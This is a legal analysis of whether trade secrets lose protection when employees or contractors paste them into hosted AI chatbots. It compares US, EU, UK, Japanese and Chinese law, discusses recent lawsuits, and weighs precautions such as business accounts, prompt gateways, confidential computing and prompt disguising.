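An employee usually owes the employer a duty of confidentiality, either from a signed agreement or from the circumstances of the job. An engineer who pastes the settings into a personal ChatGPT account against instructions lacks the "express or implied consent" described in the DTSA, and may have misappropriated them even if the engineer only wanted to shorten the coating cycle.

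Pasting a trade secret into a hosted model without permission does not by itself end the owner's right. If it did, owners would lose their claim against a disloyal employee as soon as the employee disclosed the secret. Unless the information becomes generally known, the owner can still sue the employee, as well as a rival who steals the same information another way.

*The AI Knows Too Much* (National Law Review, 2026), by lawyers at Sheppard Mullin, takes the harsher view that an employee's intentions are largely irrelevant. It argues that a well-meaning engineer who debugs code in an unapproved tool creates "the same legal problem as a bad actor" who takes the data deliberately. The practical danger is the same, because the provider has the same text in both cases. But the comparison doesn't seem to show that the owner loses legal protection. Deliberate theft by an employee is the standard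 example of misappropriation, and an owner who took reasonable care does not forfeit a secret because somebody stole it.

The well-meaning engineer may be a harder case for the owner than the thief. Nobody would treat a theft as the company's own act, because the thief is working against the company. But the engineer is using the chatbot to finish a task that a manager assigned, probably on a company laptop during office hours. A rival's lawyer could argue that the company benefits from the faster work and should accept the consequences of how its staff do it. To avoid that conclusion, the owner has to show that its rules prohibited using the chatbot this way and that it took those rules seriously.

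The choice of account also matters. Judge Tigar relied on Trinidad's acceptance of OpenAI's terms. An engineer who opens a personal account accepts those terms individually, and the company may not know the account exists. The company can reasonably argue that it never agreed to let OpenAI train on its settings. But OpenAI has made no promises to the company either, so the company can rely only on the engineer's duty.

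### Enforced bans, ignored bans and no rule at all

Suppose the coating company forbids its engineers to put furnace settings into outside AI services, blocks those services on its network, and has disciplined someone who broke the rule. An engineer photographs the screen with a phone and uploads the picture from home. The engineer has clearly breached a duty, and the company did not consent, even by implication. It could have prevented the upload only with measures such as confiscating phones at the door, which courts do not usually demand. Because the company did not make the disclosure itself, it should keep its protection unless the settings get out. A rival could still point to other security weaknesses, such as a shared drive that anyone in the building could open, but the upload would add little to the rival's case.

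Now suppose the company has the same ban in its handbook, but nobody follows it. Engineers use consumer chatbots openly, a supervisor praises them for finishing reports faster, and the company reimburses their subscriptions. If the company later accused an engineer of misappropriation, the engineer could argue that the company had consented by its conduct. A court that agreed would probably treat the engineer's prompt as the company's own disclosure if the company sued a rival. The written ban might even weaken the company's case, because it shows that the company understood the danger and still did nothing about it.

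When engineers ignore a chatbot ban, the company is closer to having enforced it if they hid their use from managers who made a reasonable effort to check, and closer to having consented if managers knew or chose not to look. Statistics about other companies' employees show only that the problem was foreseeable. A judge would learn more from the company's own expense claims and network records.

If a company has no rule about AI, its general confidentiality agreements still apply, and an engineer can break them by pasting secrets into a chatbot even if they don't mention chatbots. But the engineer can more easily say that using a chatbot seemed like using a spreadsheet or a search engine, and that nobody had suggested otherwise. The company may then have a weak claim against the engineer and struggle to answer a rival who says it let its staff decide for themselves what to share.

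In early 2023, a company could more easily excuse having no guidance on employees' use of AI. CIO Dive cites figures from the research firm Gartner showing that nearly half of human resources leaders were still working out guidance on ChatGPT. After three years of publicity about Samsung, a company with valuable process data would have trouble explaining why it still had none. Even so, a court should look at the company's other precautions before deciding that it has lost trade secret protection. If only six engineers could open the file, and all of them had signed agreements and knew that the settings were secret, the lack of an AI rule is one gap in an otherwise careful system.

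In March 2023, Samsung's semiconductor division allowed staff to use the tool but told them to be careful, an arrangement that does not fit neatly into any of these categories. In an American court, a rival would argue that Samsung had removed a working block, let a whole division use a service that trained on what people typed, and relied on a vague notice. Samsung would reply that the notice told employees not to enter private information, that they did so anyway, and that it investigated and tightened the rules within weeks. Samsung probably has the better argument for the source code, which any engineer would know was confidential. Its argument is weaker for the meeting, because an employee could easily have thought Samsung had just approved tasks like writing minutes.

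The timing of a policy can also matter. The National Law Review article says that courts judge an owner's measures as of the alleged misappropriation, and that a policy adopted after a disclosure gives no retroactive protection. These points can lead to different results when a policy is adopted between the two events. If the engineer pastes in the settings in March, the company adopts a strict policy in April, and a rival bribes a technician in June, the policy can't undo the March prompt. But it was in force before the bribe, which is the misappropriation in the company's lawsuit, so the company can fairly ask the judge to count it.

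### Two lawsuits against former employees

Employers have begun to mention AI tools in their lawsuits, usually alongside more familiar accusations. In *West Technology Group v. Sundstrom*, filed in federal court in Connecticut in February 2024, two Nebraska technology companies sued Karl Sundstrom, a salesman they had just fired, under the DTSA and for breach of his employment agreements. They alleged that he had used Otter, a meeting transcription service, to record confidential calls without the consent of everyone on them. They said they discovered this four days after firing him, when Otter automatically tried to join a sales call under his name. According to JD Supra's summary of the complaint, they also called Otter an "unauthorized" program and complained that Sundstrom could still reach their information through it.

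The companies also accused him of forwarding more than 200 confidential messages to his personal email and taking secrets about accounts worth $12 million, according to Law360's *West Technology Group, LLC et al v. Sundstrom* (2024). Later that month a judge ordered him to return any internal documents he still had and to swear that he had kept nothing. The parties settled in November and jointly asked for a permanent injunction.

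The published accounts of the case include no decision on whether the recorded information was secret or whether sending it to Otter affected its status. A court acted quickly to protect the information by ordering the return of documents, but a judge can do that without finally deciding whether the information qualifies as a trade secret.

If the case had continued, Sundstrom could have argued that the companies' information was no longer secret, because their own complaint said that an outside service, Otter, had received it. The obvious answer is that he put it there, and it would be strange to let an employee escape a claim by relying on his own breach of duty. His better argument would have been that the companies had tolerated Otter. If it had appeared on earlier calls under his name and colleagues had said nothing, he could have asked why the companies objected only after they fired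 him.

JD Supra's article warns employers that using an AI tool to record a confidential meeting can lead to a misappropriation claim, and that information may not qualify as a trade secret if people readily share it with outside software of unknown security. These warnings are compatible because the first applies when an employee shares information against the employer's wishes, and the second applies when the employer allows the sharing.

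In the second lawsuit, the members-only hospitality platform Dorsia sued a former senior engineer in New York state court. According to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*, Dorsia alleges that he used a Claude account it paid for to plan his move to a rival startup called Rumor. He allegedly ignored a warning from Claude that he would be "toast" if he took Dorsia's confidential information with him. These are only allegations, and no ruling has been reported.

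Dorsia's main complaint is that the engineer took its secrets to a competitor, and the chats are mostly useful as evidence of what he knew and intended. But if he described Dorsia's confidential technology to Claude while planning his departure, a defendant could argue that Dorsia had disclosed it to Anthropic through an account it chose to pay for. If the account was covered by Anthropic's business terms, that argument would fail no matter who typed the chats, because Anthropic had to keep them confidential. If Dorsia was reimbursing an individual subscription, the consumer terms would apply, and Dorsia could not easily call the account unauthorised. It could still say that it was paying for help with its own software and had never agreed to let an employee use its secrets to plan a move to a rival.

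### Contractors and clients' secrets

Suppose the coating company gives its settings to a consultant under an NDA, and the consultant pastes them into a personal chatbot account. Most NDAs let the recipient share information only with people who need it and who accept similar duties. If the chatbot's provider has not promised confidentiality, the consultant has probably broken the NDA, even if the NDA never mentions AI. The coating company did not make this disclosure, and it had done what trade secret law requires by getting a promise of confidentiality before sharing the settings.

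If the consultant used a business account, they may not have breached the NDA. That depends on whether the NDA allows disclosure to the consultant's own suppliers and whether the provider's confidentiality duties are as strict as the consultant's. An NDA that limits disclosure to named employees would prohibit sharing the secret even through a well-protected account.

If an owner shares a secret with a consultant who has no NDA or other duty of confidentiality, the problem starts with that disclosure, as it did in *Farmers Edge*. The consultant's later use of a chatbot would hardly matter.

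An owner may also weaken its claim by tolerating a contractor's use of AI tools. Suppose the NDA bans outside AI tools, but the consultant mentions in every progress report that a free chatbot helped to analyse the data, and the coating company keeps sending more. A court could treat this ban like the handbook that nobody follows. An owner that bans such tools and objects as soon as it hears of a breach is in a much stronger position, even though it can't monitor the consultant's computers. If the NDA doesn't mention AI, the owner can still rely on its general terms. Following JD Supra's advice to prohibit unauthorised AI use expressly would mainly avoid a dispute about what those terms mean.

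The secret an employee pastes often belongs to someone else. An engine manufacturer might send the coating company confidential drawings of a turbine blade, and an engineer there might paste them into a consumer chatbot along with the furnace settings. The manufacturer owns the secret in the drawings and disclosed them only to a supplier under an NDA, so it should keep its trade secret protection and have a claim for breach of contract against the coating company.

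The coating company can't defend against that claim by saying that its engineer acted without permission. It promised to keep the drawings confidential, and a company is normally responsible when its employees break such a promise. The coating company might therefore have to accept responsibility for the prompt in its dispute with the manufacturer, while arguing in a lawsuit against a rival that the prompt was not its own act. The two positions are compatible because the manufacturer needs to show only that the coating company broke its promise, whereas the rival has to persuade a court that the company consented to the disclosure or failed to take reasonable care.

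Recorded meetings and uploaded contract files can also expose the secrets of people who may never learn of it. Customers on Sundstrom's calls may have discussed their own plans while Otter was recording. If the documents a CISA official uploaded to ChatGPT included a bidder's confidential prices, the bidder did not choose or know about the upload. The bidder should not lose trade secret protection because the official was careless, unless it gave the government the prices without any assurance of confidentiality, as Monsanto did with data it submitted before 1972.

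### Why prompt action matters

An owner that learns its secret was pasted into a prompt should act quickly, partly because it may still be able to limit the damage. In 2023 OpenAI said in guidance quoted by Rappler that it was "not able to delete specific prompts". Users can now delete chats, but this doesn't remove the data from models already trained on it. Deleting a chat the same day makes it less likely to end up in a training run than leaving it in the account for a year.

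Telling the provider can also change the provider's legal position. When the engineer pastes the page, the provider normally has no reason to know that the engineer is breaking a duty. It would have reason to know if the company wrote to identify the account and the chat and explain that the engineer had no right to share the settings. If the provider trained on the page after that, the company would have a better claim than if it had kept quiet. The rule for secrets learned by accident or mistake is stricter on timing, because the recipient must have known, or had reason to know, of the mistake before materially changing its position. A provider would probably argue that training a model is such a change.

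Acting quickly after a disclosure is also evidence of care. The owner in *Fireworks Spectacular* kept its protection after a good-faith error partly because it acted as soon as it found out. A company that discovers an engineer's chats and does nothing has begun to let its ban go unenforced, and the next engineer who pastes secrets can cite that inaction.

Trade secret lawsuits that don't involve prompts show how fast a careful owner can move. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* describes xAI's complaint against Li, a former researcher who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says it found his copying on August 11 in a routine review of security logs and demanded the files back. Within a week it had met him twice, obtained what it calls a confession and begun to examine his devices. It still could not secure everything, because he had allegedly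 changed the password to an important account on the day xAI discovered the copying. In *West Technology*, the court ordered Sundstrom to return documents within three weeks of his dismissal.

An engineer's prompt needs slightly different handling. The company should save a copy of the chat before anyone deletes it, because it may later have to prove exactly which settings the engineer disclosed, and a rival could accuse it of destroying evidence. If the chat is in a personal account, only the engineer may be able to find and delete it. The company also often depends on the engineer to report the mistake. A threat of dismissal like Samsung's helps show a court that the ban is serious, but it also gives the engineer a strong reason to hide the mistake.

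## How the law differs outside the United States

The *Monsanto* sentence binds nobody outside the United States. Suppose the turbine-coating company also has plants in Germany, England, Japan and China, and an engineer at each one pastes the furnace settings into a chatbot. The laws protecting the settings have a common basis in Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Members must protect information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and "has been subject to reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it so. Each legal system words these conditions a little differently:

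| | Secrecy | Value | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not generally known to, or readily ascertainable by, others who could profit from it | Independent economic value | Take reasonable measures |
| EU and UK | Not generally known among, or readily accessible to, people who normally deal with such information | Commercial value because it is secret | Take reasonable steps under the circumstances |
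| China | Not known to the public | Commercial value | Take appropriate confidentiality measures |
| Japan | Not publicly known | Useful for business | Manage it as a secret |

### The European Union

The EU's definition of a trade secret, in Article 2 of *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), follows TRIPS almost word for word. National Law Review's *Protections Afforded by EU Trade Secrets Directive* notes that it also resembles the American model law. The German plant is in much the same position on secrecy as an American one.

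The Directive does not list the steps an owner must take, as Winston & Strawn's *EU Trade Secrets Directive* points out, but an owner who cannot show that it took any may lose protection. Under the Directive's definition of a trade secret, telling one person who has no duty of confidentiality does not by itself end protection. A judge could therefore treat putting the secret in a prompt as one fact in deciding whether the company took reasonable steps, much as the Fifth Circuit did with the disclosures in *Fourtek*.

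The provider's contract matters in Europe too. Under Article 4 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive, it is unlawful to disclose a secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement or other duty not to disclose it, or to use it in breach of a duty to limit its use. A provider that trained on a customer's prompts after promising not to could therefore be liable, as it could under the DTSA.

European law is less clear about a competitor who extracts the settings from a trained model. WIPO's summary of the Directive lists observing, studying or testing a publicly available product among the lawful ways to acquire a secret. A chatbot is available to the public, so the competitor could argue that it merely tested a product. The company would answer that getting around a model's safeguards fails the Directive's general standard of honest commercial practice. As under American law, that answer would be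 much weaker if an ordinary question had been enough to extract the settings.

### Breach of confidence in England

The United Kingdom adopted the same definition in the *Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018*, which took effect on June 9, 2018 and stayed in force after Brexit. The reasonable-steps requirement was new to the UK. English judges had long protected secrets through a separate claim called breach of confidence, and owners can still use it under the regulations where its remedies are wider.

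The usual starting point is *Coco v A. N. Clark* (1969). Marco Coco had designed a moped and discussed making it with an engineering company, without a contract. The talks broke down and the company produced its own moped. Mr Justice Megarry said that a claimant must show that the information was confidential, that the recipient got it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence, and that the recipient used it without permission. That duty arises if a reasonable person in the recipient's place would have realised that the information was given in confidence. Megarry thought the business talks were enough to create the duty, but he found Coco's evidence on the other points weak and refused an injunction.

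A recipient can owe this duty without having dealt with the owner. In the *Spycatcher* case, *Attorney General v Guardian Newspapers (No 2)* (1988), Lord Goff gave the example of an obviously confidential document that a fan blows out of a window into a crowded street, where a passer-by picks it up. The passer-by owes the duty because they have notice that the document is confidential.

A claim for breach of confidence could make a difference when the coating company sues the rival that bribed a technician. The rival knows that the settings are confidential, and the claim has no separate requirement that the owner took reasonable measures. The rival could still argue that the settings had lost their confidential nature, but a copy on one provider's servers is far from public knowledge. An English court could therefore reach the sensible result where an American court applying *Monsanto* strictly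 would not.

The claim is less useful against the provider. A reasonable person running a service open to anyone would not assume that every prompt was sent in confidence, especially if the service's terms allow training. Where a contract already sets out the parties' duties of confidence, English judges do not ordinarily add wider ones, as in *Vercoe v Rutland Fund Management* (2010). The American reasoning in *Marketel* is similar. If the company wrote to the provider about the engineer's chat, the provider would have notice that the information was confidential, as the passer-by had, but its written terms might still defeat the claim.

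### Japan's emphasis on what staff can recognise

Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act protects useful business information that its owner manages as a secret and that is not publicly known. The fullest official explanation of these requirements is in the *Management Guidelines for Trade Secrets* (2003), which the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry last revised in March 2025. The guidelines do not bind courts, and Japan's Supreme Court had not ruled on the requirements by then.

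METI thinks the main purpose of the management requirement is to let employees know which information they must keep secret, so that nobody faces an unexpected accusation later. The owner must take some measures, but they need only be enough for staff to recognise easily that the company wants the information kept secret. Some of the court decisions METI cites are very forgiving:

- In 2003 the Osaka District Court protected information at a company of ten people that had used no passwords or confidentiality labels, because everyone could tell that it was secret.
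- In 2008 the same court protected information on a computer whose shared password was written on a label stuck to the machine.

METI discusses secrets much like the coating company's, such as reaction temperatures, reaction times and mixing ratios. When the scope of such a secret is clear to the few employees involved, telling them which categories are secret can be enough. A temporary or accidental lapse does not undo this. If the Japanese engineers knew that furnace settings were secret, one engineer's forbidden prompt should not change what the others understood.

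METI also departs from the *Monsanto* rule. It explains that under patent law, telling an invention to one person with no duty of confidentiality can make it public, but a trade secret may still count as not publicly known if the few people who have it in fact keep it to themselves. METI also says that sharing a secret with another company without an NDA does not automatically mean that the owner failed to manage it as a secret.

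This leniency has a limit. METI warns that if a company gives its secrets to another company for no special reason and without indicating that they are confidential, its own employees who know about it may no longer recognise the information as secret. The company could then lose its protection. A manager who openly pastes furnace settings into a free chatbot would create much the same problem, but an engineer who does it secretly at home would not.

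### What the Japanese guidelines say about generative AI

The 2025 revision added advice on cloud storage and generative AI. Storing secrets on an outside cloud service does not forfeit protection if the owner still manages them as secret. For obviously important information, a password on the cloud account or a confidentiality rule for staff may be enough.

METI is more cautious about AI. It says that if one division of a company uses the company's secret in a generative AI system, and the system later outputs it in that division or another, the output alone does not end protection. But METI adds in a footnote that if the company provides the secret to a third party, such as a generative AI provider, a court may find that the company did not manage it as a secret. The footnote does not mention confidentiality clauses or zero data retention.

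METI's replies to public comments on its draft revision of the trade secret guidelines, *「営業秘密管理指針（改訂案）」に対する主な御意見及びそれに対する考え方* (2025), record a request to state that protection survives if a company enters information into a generative AI service intending to keep it secret, and the provider either has only limited access for monitoring or neither accesses nor stores it. The request included cases where the company had opted out. METI did not add the statement, but said it would watch the technology and the debate and consider the comment at the next revision. It did replace a reference to training data with broader wording about using information in generative AI, after a commenter raised the concern that the original wording would exclude prompts. The example given of such use is still a company training a model.

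Japanese lawyers writing in Gershenson and Pope's guide interpret the warning as applying only when an outside service uses the information for training. This reading is narrower than the footnote, which covers any provision to a third party, but it fits the guidelines as a whole better. An AI provider that promises confidentiality and does not train on the text is hard to distinguish from the cloud companies METI accepts, though METI has not said so explicitly.

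Under METI's guidelines, a secret does not become publicly known merely because it is published on the dark web after a hack. The owner does lose protection if anyone can get the secret by simply analysing a product, but not if this reverse engineering takes special skill and considerable time. In 2016 the Osaka District Court refused to protect an alloy's composition because a common and affordable test revealed it. A court could take the same approach to text that a model has memorised. That would favour the coating company if a competitor needed tens of thousands of queries to extract the text.

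### China's new rules

China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, amended in 2025, requires "appropriate" confidentiality measures, as Allen & Gledhill's *China issues new Trade Secret Protection Regulations* (2026) translates the term. The difference from "reasonable" is slight. Under a 2020 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, judges ask whether the owner took reasonable measures before the alleged infringement, considering factors such as the secret's value and whether others could recognise the measures. Under the same interpretation, a court can find a duty of confidentiality without a written clause, based on good faith, the nature of the contract and trade custom, if the recipient knew or should have known that the information was a trade secret.

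New trade secret rules from China's market regulator took effect on June 1, 2026. They replace rules from 1995, according to China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026). Under the new rules, owners can complain to officials instead of, or as well as, going to court. Officials can order an infringer to stop and impose fines of up to 5 million yuan, but cannot award damages, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations*.

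China's trade secret rules expressly cover data, algorithms and code, according to *China strengthens trade secret protections* (Lu, 2026), a note for employers. Lu expects employers to need measures aimed at digital and remote work, because general measures may no longer be enough. On that view, a Chinese plant with a standard confidentiality agreement but no instructions about chatbots would have a weak trade secret case.

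### The Beijing dismissal case

A Beijing case shows how little an employer can prove with general confidentiality rules. The Chaoyang District People's Court publicised the case in October 2026, and national television covered it in November. A woman identified as Ms Wu checked compliance in the legal department of an insurance company and had signed several confidentiality agreements. In July 2024 she uploaded a table of problems found in company audits to an outside AI platform to help analyse the data and make slides. A month later the company dismissed her for seriously breaking its information security rules. It argued that the table might leak because the platform kept users' data to improve its models.

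An arbitration panel cancelled the dismissal, and both sides went to court. The judge, Chai Xu, also ruled for Wu, for three main reasons set out in 中国之声's *员工借助AI辅助办公遭辞退* (2026), a state radio report:

- The company's own rules punished only intentional violations. Wu was trying to do her job better, and her managers had recommended AI tools.
- The company had confidentiality rules, but none that expressly banned outside AI tools, and it had given no training on them.
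- The company did not prove that the table was confidential or that the upload had caused a leak, a financial loss or damage to its reputation.

The court ordered the company to take Wu back and pay her just over 46,000 yuan. An appeal court upheld the ruling, as 央视新闻's *把数据表上传AI平台被辞退引发劳动争议 法院判了* (2026) reports.

In this employment dispute, the court had to decide whether Wu's conduct justified the harshest penalty an employer can impose. It did not rule on whether the table was a trade secret or had stopped being one. The table was also a poor candidate for trade secret protection. Chai told the newspaper China Youth Daily that the table described each possible problem in a few words, without details (胡, 2026, *员工用AI辅助办公被辞退*). A page of exact furnace settings would be easier to defend as confidential.

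The ruling still suggests that an owner may have to connect its confidentiality measures to the particular information and how it was used. The insurer could produce agreements, policies and training records, but could not connect them to this table or to this use of it. In a trade secret case, a rival could make the same criticism and add that managers had encouraged staff to use AI tools. A Chinese owner has some help that the insurer lacked, because once it offers preliminary evidence of its confidentiality measures and of infringement, the defendant must prove that the information is not a trade secret.

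One part of the reasoning favours owners. Chai would not infer a serious risk of a leak merely from the platform's general terms on keeping data. If a court in a trade secret case took the same view, the chatbot's terms alone would not be enough for a rival to show that the furnace settings had become public. The rival could still use those terms to argue that the company's precautions were inadequate. The worry about uploads also has some basis. 杜 (2026), in *员工用AI办公被解雇”是一个值得警惕的信号*, a newspaper commentary on the case, mentions accusations that ZCode, a Chinese coding tool, automatically uploaded companies' complete source code and access credentials.

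## Which precautions count as reasonable

An owner can lose trade secret protection by guarding the secret badly in other ways, even if the provider has promised confidentiality. The statutes don't list the measures an owner must take. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit explained that a court can decide whether a precaution is reasonable to expect by comparing what it costs with the loss it prevents.

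### Weighing cost against loss

Rockwell made newspaper printing presses and often hired machine shops to make replacement parts. The shops needed drawings showing each part's materials, dimensions, tolerances and methods of manufacture. According to the opinion, which WIPO reproduces, Rockwell kept these drawings in a vault. Its 200 engineers had to sign each drawing out, and both the engineers and the machine shops signed confidentiality agreements. But engineers and shops could make copies, and Rockwell did not enforce its rule that shops return a drawing after filling an order. It also let losing bidders keep their drawings. Tens of thousands of copies were outside the vault, many outside the company.

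The president of DEV Industries, a rival of Rockwell, had worked for Rockwell. Another DEV employee had also worked there, until Rockwell fired him after a guard caught him removing drawings from the plant. When Rockwell sued, it found 100 of its drawings in DEV's possession. DEV said it had got them lawfully from customers or machine shops, but could not say which ones. The trial judge ruled for DEV without a trial because he thought Rockwell had not tried hard enough to keep the drawings secret.

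The Seventh Circuit reversed. Posner wrote that Rockwell could have done more, but that stricter controls cost money and slow people down. If Rockwell had banned copying, a team of engineers would have had to share one drawing, and the machine shops could hardly have worked. He concluded that "perfect security is not optimum security". Whether Rockwell's precautions were reasonable depended on whether more security would have been worth the expense and delay, and he thought a judge could decide that without a trial only in an extreme case.

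Under this test, a precaution is worth taking if its yearly cost C is less than (p₀ − p₁) × L, where p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of losing the secret without and with the precaution, and L is the loss if the secret gets out. Suppose the turbine-coating company's settings are worth $10 million, and business accounts would cost $40,000 a year and cut the chance of a leak from 1% to 0.2%. The accounts would prevent an expected loss of $80,000 a year, so the company should buy them. If banning hosted models altogether would then cut the chance from 0.2% to 0.1% but waste $500,000 of engineers' time, the ban would not be worth it, because it would prevent an expected loss of only $10,000.

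These numbers are invented, and Posner admitted that nobody can answer the question as precisely as they can ask it. L has to mean the commercial harm from a competitor getting the settings. If it included the loss of legal protection, the reasoning would be circular, because the court is deciding whether the company should lose that protection.

Posner gave several reasons for requiring precautions. Strong precautions make it less likely that a rival got the secret lawfully, and they are evidence that the secret is valuable. An owner who has let the information become public would get a windfall by suing someone who could have taken it freely. On this reasoning, one prompt on a well-protected account should do little harm to the owner's claim, because it gives a rival no lawful way to get the settings. But Posner also compared handing over a secret without restrictions to abandoning property,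 and a prompt on a consumer account is closer to that kind of handover.

### Does widespread AI use lower the standard or raise it?

Ordinary business practice affects both sides of Posner's comparison. As more companies use hosted models, an owner can argue that refusing to use them would put it at a disadvantage, just as Rockwell would have struggled without outside machine shops. Klemchuk's *Protecting Trade Secrets When Employees Use AI*, a law firm's guide, adds that a total ban may be unrealistic when employees can open AI tools on their own devices. These points make it easier to defend sharing a secret with a provider under suitable controls.

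A rival would reply that safeguards have become cheap and familiar too, so an owner has less excuse for not using them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) quotes several trade secret lawyers who expect AI to raise the standard for reasonable precautions. One of them, James Pooley, compares AI to hacking, which made secrets easier to steal, so owners needed better computer security to keep legal protection.

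In *Smash v. Kanda* (2020), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that Smash, a company that sells franchises for compacting rubbish, had probably not taken reasonable steps to protect secrets it discussed on Zoom. A man posing as a prospective buyer had joined its calls, and Smash accused him of using its secrets to start a competitor. Smash used the same meeting code for every call, required no password, and left off the waiting room, a feature that lets a host screen people before admitting them. An employee was supposed to take a roll call and remove anyone who did not belong, but didn't, and twenty people whom nobody could identify listened in. Holding business calls on Zoom was normal, but that didn't excuse Smash's failure to use protections that came with the product. The ruling was preliminary, and the court had already found that most of the information wasn't secret.

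Both arguments are right, because they concern different decisions. Widespread use makes it more reasonable to let engineers use a hosted model, but it also makes the lack of a confidentiality clause harder to justify. According to Bloomberg Government's lawyers, many companies have moved to enterprise platforms and banned public ones. This custom also favours careful owners, since an owner whose staff use consumer accounts can't easily say that everyone else does the same.

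The standard should not rise without limit. Gershenson and Pope worry about an arms race in which companies spend more and more on protecting secrets and less on developing them. They also point out that precautions against stagecoach robbery are unlikely to be enough against digital piracy. Posner's test allows for both concerns, because it requires an owner to respond to new dangers but not to match every precaution its richest competitor takes.

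### Accounts, rules and records

A business account protects secrets mainly through the provider's promise of confidentiality. Using one is also evidence that the company thought about where its secrets would go. Vinti and Choy advise companies to require staff to use company accounts rather than personal subscriptions, because the contract covers only company accounts. The account's login is much weaker evidence of reasonable precautions. HeplerBroom's *Shhhhhhh!! It’s a Trade Secret!* describes *Wayman Fire Protection v. Premium Fire & Security*, in which the Delaware Court of Chancery held that "merely password protecting" sales data was not a reasonable effort to keep it confidential.

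The company also needs rules about what staff may put into the account. Klemchuk thinks an instruction not to disclose trade secrets is too vague, because employees may not know which information qualifies. It suggests dividing information into three classes. At the coating company, engineers might use any approved tool for published data sheets, use only the business account for ordinary process notes, and need permission before putting exact temperatures, hold times and gas flows into any outside service. These rules control which secrets leave the company and help prove that staff knew which information was secret.

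Posner rejected DEV's argument that Rockwell had weakened its claim to its real secrets by putting the same confidentiality notice on drawings that weren't secret. He reasoned that an owner who labels too little would be accused of carelessness. The coating company can therefore put doubtful documents in the strictest class without losing protection for its real secrets, though engineers may stop taking the class seriously if it includes documents that clearly aren't secret.

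A company can enforce its written rules with software that blocks unapproved AI services, or that sends every prompt through a gateway that looks for sensitive text and stops or edits it. It can use the gateway's logs to show a court what did and didn't leave the company. But a log that keeps whole prompts is another copy of the secret, and Vinti and Choy warn that such copies can survive much longer than anyone intended. The company therefore has to decide whether to record the full text or only who sent a prompt, when, and to which service. It also has to read the alerts and follow up on them. A log of fifty blocked prompts from the same engineer, with no sign that anyone spoke to him, would help a rival argue that the company didn't take reasonable precautions.

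Blocking can also lead engineers to use AI tools on their phones, where the company has no contract and no log. This may happen if the approved tool is too slow or the filter stops too many harmless prompts. Training can reduce this problem if it explains why the rule exists and how to request an exception. Vinti and Choy recommend having every employee confirm in writing that they have read and understood the AI policy. They say this has been shown to improve compliance, but they cite no study. A signed confirmation does at least make it hard for an engineer to claim not to have known the rule, and it would have helped the Beijing insurer that dismissed an employee without training her on AI tools.

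A company can't prove any of this convincingly if it doesn't follow its own procedures, as Smash found with its roll call. Klemchuk likewise says that a simple policy the company applies consistently may be more persuasive than a detailed one nobody follows.

### Keeping the text from the provider

If the company runs a model on its own machines, the engineer's page never reaches an outside provider, and the argument for forfeiture fails because it depends on the owner having told another party. The company still has to control who inside can use the model and read its saved conversations. It also has to buy the hardware, keep it secure and usually accept a less capable model. Vinti and Choy note that most organisations prefer hosted services partly because they offer the newest models. A judge applying Posner's test should not require every owner to run its own model, but might ask why a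 company that already had one sent its most valuable settings elsewhere.

An AI assistant installed on the company's own computer may still send text to a hosted model, and it can introduce security risks of its own. In early 2026 the makers of OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on the user's computer, disclosed 341 malicious add-ons in its online marketplace, according to Vinti and Choy. A single attack accounted for 335 of them.

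Some hosted services use special hardware to limit what the provider can see, an approach often called confidential computing. The processor keeps the text encrypted in memory while the model works on it, so the people who operate the machine can't simply read it. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the software it is running, which the customer's computer checks before sending anything. These measures restrict the company that runs the servers as well as intruders, which addresses the weakness Turret Labs discovered in guarded servers.

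Confidential computing would help an owner argue that it had used a tool without disclosing the secret to anyone. But the argument depends on what the approved software does, because encrypted memory won't stop that software from saving prompts or passing them to a training system. The owner also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever checked the software. The hardware does not create a duty of confidentiality, so the owner should still have a contract.

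In principle, a provider could compute on text that stays encrypted throughout, but a court is unlikely to expect this precaution because it is so slow. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best such methods took more than 16 minutes to run BERT, a small and old language model, once.

### Removing or disguising the details

The easiest precaution is often to leave the secret out. The engineer could ask how hold time generally affects a coating without giving the company's own hold time. Posner's opinion supports this, because he accepted that making part of a document public doesn't end protection for the rest. But the answer to a general question may not help much, and an engineer who wants to shorten a particular cycle has to describe it somehow.

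Roy Chowdhury and colleagues designed a program, Preempt, that disguises sensitive details before a prompt leaves the user's computer. It first labels names, account numbers, ages, sums of money and similar items. Then it treats them in one of two ways:

- If the model needs only the format of an item, as with a name or a credit card number, Preempt encrypts it into something with the same format. A 16-digit card number becomes another 16-digit number. When the answer comes back, Preempt uses a secret key to restore the original.
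- If the model needs the size of a number, as with a salary, Preempt replaces it with a random number that is probably close. It can't restore the original in the answer.

A setting called ε (epsilon) controls how close the replacement is likely to be to the true value. If the true value is x, the chance of showing i is proportional to e^(−ε|x − i|/2). With ε at 1, a value ten steps from the truth is less than 1% as likely to appear as the true value. With ε at 0.1, it is about 61% as likely, so the disguise is much stronger. Preempt divides ε among the numbers in a prompt, so if a page has ten furnace settings and a total ε of 1, each setting would get an ε of 0.1 and the stronger disguise.

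The disguised prompts worked well for some tasks. Their translations scored nearly the same as those of the original text, and the model correctly answered every test question that involved finding facts or comparing figures in documents. Calculations were less accurate. On a set of multi-step financial questions, the typical error was about 4% with ε at 1 and 40% with ε at 0.1. For a furnace at 1,000 degrees, even a 4% error is 40 degrees, which could ruin a batch of parts.

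Preempt also protects only details that are sensitive on their own, and it leaves protecting the meaning of the whole prompt to future work. That is a serious gap for trade secrets, because the valuable part of a coating process might be the order of the steps or the decision to add a gas halfway through, and changing every number would not hide that.

In *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, Grötzner and Tippe (2026) tried to hide meaning as well, by having a language model rewrite the prompt in more general terms. A project's code name, for example, might become "a strategic internal initiative". They report that this removed 90% of the risk for trade secrets, while ordinary pattern-matching software removed less than 5%.

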